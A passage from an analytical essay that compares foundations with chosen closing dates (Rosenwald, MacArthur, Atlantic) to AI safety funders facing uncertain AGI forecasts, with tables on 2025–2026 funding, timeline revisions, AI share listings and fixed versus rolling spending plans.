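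Kramer could reasonably answer that MacArthur supported the field for about forty years, longer than the Olin, Atlantic or Markey trustees could have after deciding to close. A permanent endowment made that possible but did not oblige MacArthur to stay.

### Why some work outlasts its funder

Buildings and trained people last because most of the cost comes at the start. A trained scientist doesn't need the same grant again, but a research group that monitors nuclear weapons policy has to pay salaries every month. Buildings still need maintenance. The National Park Service's *Julius Rosenwald and the Rosenwald Schools* (2024) recommends taking over the San Domingo School in Maryland, now a community centre, partly because the people who look after it are growing old.

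Grant-funded work seems most likely to last when another funder has its own reasons to continue it. Rosenwald secured one before he built anything by requiring each school to join the public system. The Aaron Diamond Foundation's AIDS laboratory could compete for government research money, and it is now part of Columbia University, decades after the foundation closed. Nuclear policy groups have a much harder time finding another funder. As Toma notes, the American government spends more than a thousand times as much on nuclear weapons as private donors spend on reducing the risk. But these groups exist partly to challenge government policy, and they can hardly expect the government to pay for that.

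Long notice gives grantees time to look for other funders, but there may not be any. MacArthur's ten core grantees had a few years' notice and flexible money, and more than half still found no funder to replace it. With ten years they might have done better, or at least shrunk gradually and helped their staff find other work. Notice may help most in fields with many funders, but grantees in those fields are also the least likely to need it.

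A departing funder can also leave a grantee an endowment, but this is expensive. At a real return of 5%, replacing a grant of $335,000 a year forever would take $6.7 million up front, and replacing it for ten years would take about $2.6 million. A foundation that endowed every grantee could support far fewer of them. It would also be creating the kind of permanent funds Rosenwald objected to, controlled by the grantees' trustees instead of its own.

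Survival isn't always a good result. Toma, who has closed a nonprofit herself, argues that some funders keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support" out of loyalty or ego, and that MacArthur's exit was a good moment for some groups to merge or close. A group that disbands after winning its campaign has also done better than one that survives for thirty years without changing anything.

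### The missing comparison

No study has compared the results of similar foundations with and without closing dates. Francie Ostrower compared how the two kinds of foundation described their practices, but not what their grants achieved. The Rosenwald and Markey studies compare people who received help with people who didn't, which is the right way to judge a grant but can't show whether a closing date improved it.

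It would be hard to compare the results of foundations that closed on purpose with those of perpetual ones, because only a few large foundations have chosen to close and they differed in other ways that affect results. Their donors were more often alive, for example, and their boards had usually known the donor well. They also chose different causes. If Atlantic achieved more per dollar than Hewlett, that might be because health care in Vietnam was an easier problem than climate change.

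Foundations also paid for or commissioned much of the evidence about themselves, including the Markey evaluation, the report on MacArthur's exit and most of the detailed accounts of Atlantic. Some of these are quite frank, and the National Academies, which carried out the Markey evaluation, have a reputation to protect. But a foundation decides which questions to pay for, and people who hope for another grant have reason to be polite. Aaronson and Mazumder had no such reason, since they worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago some sixty years after the Rosenwald Fund closed, but a closing date had little effect on the programme they studied.

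A more modest study could use the tax returns that American nonprofits file publicly. A researcher could list the grantees of several foundations that closed, find similar organisations whose funders stayed, and follow both groups' income and staff for ten years. A third group could be organisations whose perpetual funder changed its mind, as MacArthur did. This would show how a foundation's closing affects its grantees' survival, and whether long notice helps. Finding out whether the grantees' work did any good would still require tracing the people they served, as Aaronson and Mazumder did.

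## Does a forecast AI deadline work like a chosen closing date?

Atlantic's trustees knew from 2002 that they would stop making grants in about 2016, and they adjusted nearly everything to fit. AI safety donors who think AGI will make later giving pointless have no such year to plan around. Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive and keep revising their estimates. Donors also disagree about whether money will lose its value then.

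### The case for spending before AGI

If AI goes badly, people may be dead or have lost control of the future, and no donor will be able to help them. If it goes well, the world may be so rich that it hardly needs donors. A biologist who posts as ScienceMon (2025) reasoned this way in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* and leaned towards giving heavily to global health while there was still time. The argument is stronger for AI safety, because those grants might also affect which outcome happens.

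Organisations also need time to grow. A new AI safety group needs a founder, and then has to hire people, learn what it is good at and earn the trust of officials or AI companies. A donor who waits until a year before AGI can pay for more staff but can't make up for the years of growth the group missed. Some projects, such as testing which crops would grow after a nuclear war, are slow for physical reasons.

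*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) adds an argument about other donors. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year and supplies half of all the money in the field. The donor could instead invest in AI companies, wait for the shares to rise tenfold and give $10 billion. But other future donors mostly hold AI shares too, so the $100 billion a year they might have given becomes $1 trillion, and the donor's share falls from half to 1%. That $1 trillion is more than Americans gave to all causes in 2025, which was about $617 billion according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The argument also works with smaller sums, provided the other donors do give and the best projects get funded first.

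### The case for holding money back

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about early research, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson reject the idea that AGI is a deadline for spending. They expect an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously, and they argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during it. Investments in AI might by then have returned 10 to 100 times the original sum. Donors could also pay for as many AI researchers as they wanted, whereas human organisations are limited in how quickly they can hire.

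MacAskill would still fund the best opportunities available now, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to Carol N, who had seen a draft, he thought a large donor might give about 5% of its philanthropic money before the end of 2029. Carol N would give 30% to 50% by then. Carol N's reply appeared in the newsletter of Manifund, which passes donors' money to projects and would gain from earlier giving.

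MacAskill's plan requires donors to have trustworthy AI when its trustworthiness is most in doubt. He also worries that giving well on a large scale may take years of practice that AI labour cannot replace. If he is right, a foundation that waits will have billions to spend but know little about how to spend them well. His advice partly reflects his aims. Carol N explains that he thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary hugely in quality, so he puts more weight on steering towards a very good one. A donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction has more reason to spend early.

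A donor could also hold money back because it would do more good if AGI comes late. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in ten. An extra $100 million spent over two years would go mostly to existing groups that can't hire quickly enough to use it well, while over ten years it could train researchers who go on to train others. The donor might then sensibly plan more for the ten-year case, even though it's no more likely. But governments and other donors would also have ten years to get involved, so one donor's money might matter less.

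Money may also still matter after AGI. Caleb Maresca, commenting on ScienceMon's post, suggested that AI could replace most human labour and leave billions without work or savings, while anyone with capital grew richer. Farm animals might still need help too. Tristan Cook replied that extinction or a loss of human control seemed more likely to him, and that even a good outcome might be too strange for money to work as it does now.

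Formal models don't settle the question, because they depend on guesses like these. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended spending between 5% and 35% a year, while the model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* gave 5% a year even with AGI only a decade away.

### What AI safety funders do now

Donors are already giving much more to AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders, whose combined giving was about $550 million in 2025 and should reach about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and a few grants may appear twice because some funders give to other funders.

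| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forecasts about AI have clearly changed how it works. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026) writes that as his colleagues came to expect AGI sooner, they put more effort into finding founders and helping them start new organisations, and closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. He doesn't give a date by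 which Good Ventures plans to have spent its money.

Good Ventures' most recent explanation for giving faster, published in November 2026, doesn't mention an AI date either. It appears in a global health announcement, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). The new commitments bring the total for GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. Reid writes that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to spend faster and gives two reasons why this makes sense, neither of which depends on AGI being near. Coefficient expects much more money for global health in the next few years, so a dollar can save more lives now, before other funders take up the best opportunities. Grantees also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums.

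Other funders seem to think similarly. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, a post by a funder of alternatives to meat, reports that some grantmakers are spending more this year to make the jump to much larger sums less abrupt.

A shortage of grantmakers could slow this down. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. If they distribute $1.8 billion in 2026, each will be responsible for an average of $30 million to $60 million. lukeprog says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

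Several readers doubted this. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions. lukeprog replied that some groups were in a queue, some wanted other funders, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. So the shortage is partly a choice, since Coefficient could spend faster by lowering its standard or by starting fewer organisations itself. Julian Hazell, who also works there, wrote in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

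### The money from AI company listings

Much of the money funders expect depends on AI companies' share prices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company has put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund and matches the shares employees have pledged to charity. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity.

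Canelakes reports that the first two sources were worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading and $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion drop is a third more than the Gates Foundation's annual budget. The founders' pledges were worth another $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes them as revocable, and the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give.

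This money will take time to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders' shares could stay locked up until November 2027. Donors may then put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend grants whenever they like, with no annual minimum. The Public Benefit Fund hasn't announced a timetable.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that donors from Anthropic and OpenAI might together give about $40 billion a year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). His estimate assumed both companies listed successfully and donors spent 10% of their assets annually. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes these figures as reasonable but highly uncertain, because they depend on the value of two companies. Nobody knows how much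 of the money will go to AI safety. Charities working on global health and animal welfare are also preparing for it (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

A further problem is that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. According to Pollard, Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's success.

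### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published its changes of mind unusually carefully. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group has since forecast when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI that a leading AI company would keep using even if the alternative were to keep all its human software engineers. This milestone comes before AGI.

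| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | Coding agents speed up AI research substantially | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | A slightly stronger version of the automated coder | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| About April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | Toby Ord | AGI | Could easily be more than ten years away |
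| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | 60% likely by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The years for Lifland and Kokotajlo are medians, so each thought the event was as likely to come before that date as after it. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their forecasts had shifted gradually. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Kokotajlo's date forward by more than a year. A donor with $1 billion who responded by cutting a four-year plan to two and a half years would have had to raise annual spending from $282 million to about $435 million.

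The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. It also estimated that AI had been progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. That was faster than Kokotajlo had expected at the end of 2025.

Halstead's forecast alone spans a wide range of dates, with a 20% chance that the automated coder arrives after January 2035. He and his colleagues assume that AI companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would push the dates back. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) that AI systems improving themselves probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. All of these forecasts are at least several months old and may have changed again.

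### The two kinds of date compared

The experience of limited-life foundations applies only partly to a forecast AI deadline, and each feature of the deadline has a different closest precedent.

| | Chosen closing date | Forecast AI deadline | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The donor or board | No funder | Federal agencies with expiring budgets |
| How certain it is | Usually firm, sometimes moved earlier | Can move by a year or more within months | Atlantic's adjustments to its endowment |
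| What money is worth afterwards | Still useful in other hands | Anything from nothing to more than now | Federal year-end spending, if it is worth nothing |
| Whether other funders follow | Varies by field | Likely, but in unknown amounts | The Aaron Diamond and MacArthur foundations |
| Whether the funder's assets move with it | Usually not | Yes, for holders of AI shares | The Rosenwald Fund's Sears shares |

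AVI CHAI could bring its closing date forward when it lost money, and Bill Gates could replace an open-ended limit with a calendar year. AI safety donors can't change when AGI arrives, except perhaps slightly, by paying for work that persuades governments or companies to slow down. Like federal agencies, they face a deadline they didn't set, although an agency knows the exact date and gets a new budget the next day. The argument from donor intent doesn't apply, because a donor's worries about future trustees have nothing to do with when AGI arrives.

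Atlantic knew when it would close but not how large its endowment would be, so it based its spending on a cautious scenario for investment returns. An AI safety funder can do the same with scenarios for AGI, but it is harder to say which scenario is cautious, because a funder worried about a market crash should spend less now, while one worried about early AGI should spend more.

Harvey Dale could suggest that Atlantic pass its unsold investments on to others because the money would still be useful after the foundation closed. A donor who thinks AGI will make money worthless can't do this, so has good reason to fund even mediocre projects as the date approaches. Those projects might turn out like the ones federal agencies fund in their last week, which are rated poorly. A mediocre project is still better than unspent money unless it does harm, which in AI safety could mean helping a company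 build dangerous AI faster. One commenter on lukeprog's post thinks Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight.

The Aaron Diamond Foundation's AIDS laboratory was able to compete for government money, and AI safety donors can hope that their grantees will one day get some too. Berger told Smith that the American and British governments have set up AI safety institutes but struggle to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire people whom donors are supporting now. But Coefficient expects to supply more than half of the field's money in 2026. If the money from the listings is late, or its owners prefer other causes, a sudden cut by Coefficient could harm AI safety groups as MacArthur's exit harmed nuclear security groups, but on a larger scale.

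The fall in Sears shares didn't change how long Rosenwald's trustees had to spend what was left. With AI shares, the deadline and the amount of money are likely to change together. If AGI is coming soon, the shares will probably soar, and if progress stalls, they will probably fall. A funder with $1 billion in AI shares might end up with $2 billion to spend in two years, or $500 million to spend over ten.

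| | Two years left | Ten years left |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $1.08 billion a year | $65 million a year |
| Assets that AI news doesn't affect | $538 million a year | $130 million a year |

These figures use the level-spending formula with a 5% return after the initial change in price. With AI shares, the funder might have to spend almost 17 times as much a year in the first case as in the second, compared with about four times as much with other assets. Some donors may want the larger difference, because they will have the most money when the danger is closest. But they will benefit only if they can spend more than $1 billion a year well at short notice.

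### A fixed plan and a rolling plan

Suppose a funder has $1 billion, earns a real return of 5% and expects AGI in five years. It could fix a five-year plan and keep to it. Or it could recalculate every year, as Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, advises donors to do, because each year brings new information, including the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. If AGI still looks five years away each time, the two plans come out like this:

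| Year | Fixed five-year plan | Rolling plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $231 million | $231 million |
| 2 | $231 million | $189 million |
| 3 | $231 million | $155 million |
| 4 | $231 million | $127 million |
| 5 | $231 million | $104 million |
| Total spent | $1,155 million | About $806 million |
| Left at the end | Nothing | About $369 million |

The rolling plan spends 23% of the endowment every year. Its grants shrink by 18% a year, which is awkward for organisations trying to grow. Both plans spend faster than either side of the MacAskill debate recommends. By the end of the third year, the fixed plan has spent $693 million and the rolling plan $575 million.

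### Which mistake costs more

If AGI arrives when forecast and money is worthless afterwards, the funder with the rolling plan has spent $349 million less than it could have and has $369 million left that it can't use. If AGI arrives later, the funder with the fixed plan has nothing left, while the funder with the rolling plan could spend $85 million a year for five more years.

Let p be the chance that AGI arrives at the end of year five and makes money worthless. The rolling plan gives up $349 million of early grants in exchange for $369 million that will be useful with probability 1 − p. It does more good overall if

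(1 − p) × $369 million × good per later dollar > $349 million × good per early dollar

So each later dollar has to do at least 0.95 / (1 − p) times as much good as each dollar of early grants the funder gives up.

| Chance that AGI arrives on time | How much more good a later dollar must do |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as much |
| 50% | 1.9 times as much |
| 80% | 4.7 times as much |

A dollar spent later could do twice as much good as one spent early. The extra $349 million would go to the funder's weakest early grants, chosen by overworked staff, while the reserve might keep excellent organisations open after their other funders had left. But if the listings bring in tens of billions of dollars, those organisations will have other donors and the reserve will matter much less.

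For most large AI safety funders, spending too slowly is probably a worse mistake now than spending too quickly, because they expect so much new money later. This holds only while they can find good grants. The argument is also weaker for a funder whose grantees have no other funders, or one that thinks money will keep much of its value after AGI.

Both plans do badly if AGI suddenly looks closer. After two years, the rolling plan has $671 million left. If AGI then seems only a year away, the funder has to spend $704 million in the third year, up from $189 million in the second. With the fixed plan, it would have to spend $660 million. The choice of plan matters less here than whether the funder has enough staff and enough projects ready to expand.

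### Planning for a date that can move

Funders should therefore hire grantmakers before they need them. The Bechtel Foundation was still learning to manage a much larger staff years into its spend-down, and the Fund for Democratic Communities missed its spending targets until its staff knew their partners better. Hiring early is also cheap. If 20 extra grantmakers cost $250,000 each a year, the total is $5 million a year, or half a percent of a $1 billion endowment. Losing the work those people would otherwise have done may matter more than the money. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on lukeprog's post, estimated that the field already had one grantmaker for every 28 people doing direct work, and suggested that some grantmakers switch to direct work themselves. Hiring grantmakers temporarily would reduce the amount of other work lost, though temporary grantmakers are less suited to starting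 new organisations.

An AI safety funder can't tell grantees when its money will stop, but it can promise them a period of notice. It might guarantee each grantee two years of funding and renew the guarantee every year, so that grantees would have two years to look for other money after any decision to stop. This would have been little help to the MacArthur grantees who looked for other funders and found none. A funder that spends $231 million a year would also always owe its grantees $462 million, and couldn't quickly move that money elsewhere if the forecasts changed.

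The funder should keep the money it has promised in cash or safe bonds. At a real return of 2%, it needs about $449 million in bonds to cover those two years. If it puts the other $551 million in AI shares and they fall by 90%, as Rosenwald's Sears shares did, it can still pay everything it owes and has $55 million left over. If the whole $1 billion were in AI shares, the same fall would leave it with $100 million, less than a quarter of what it had promised. The danger is real for the field. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role in reducing AI risk, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed the next month.

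Selling shares can also cost a donor money. If AI shares rise tenfold, as MacAskill thinks possible, the $449 million in bonds would have been worth almost $4.5 billion if kept in AI shares. A donor who expects that rise could keep more shares by promising less. Anthropic's founders and many employees can't sell most of their shares yet, so for now they should be careful about making large promises.

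A funder that changes its plan with every new forecast will confuse its staff and grantees, but if it never changes the plan, the forecast deadline works much like a chosen closing date. Reviewing the plan once a year, and again if forecasts move by more than a year, seems a reasonable compromise. Trustees should consult forecasters who work independently of one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead share a model and much of their evidence, so their agreement should carry less weight than agreement among independent forecasters.

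Regular reviews could also become an excuse for delay, because a board can always find a forecast that justifies waiting another five years. Rosenwald and Olin each set an outer limit and left the trustees free to finish early. An AI safety funder could do the same by deciding to spend everything by 2036, or sooner if AGI looks close. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2036, the funder will have no money for good opportunities that come later and will have to rely on newer donors to fund them.

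Finally, a funder can keep a reserve without cutting its grants every year. It could put $800 million into a fixed five-year plan, which would pay for $185 million a year, and invest the other $200 million. After five years the reserve would be worth $255 million, enough for $59 million a year for another five. The funder could also spend the reserve earlier if there were a clear warning shortly before AGI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, such a warning greatly improved the chances of success when funders still had money to spend.

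The warning may never come, or may come too late. Spending $255 million in six months would be nearly three times the planned rate, so the funder would need to know in advance which organisations could use the money. The reserve could also become a permanent endowment if nobody decides when to spend it. To prevent this, the board could write down the conditions for spending the reserve when it creates it. The board might release half if an AI company reports that its systems can do most of its research unaided, and the rest by 2036.
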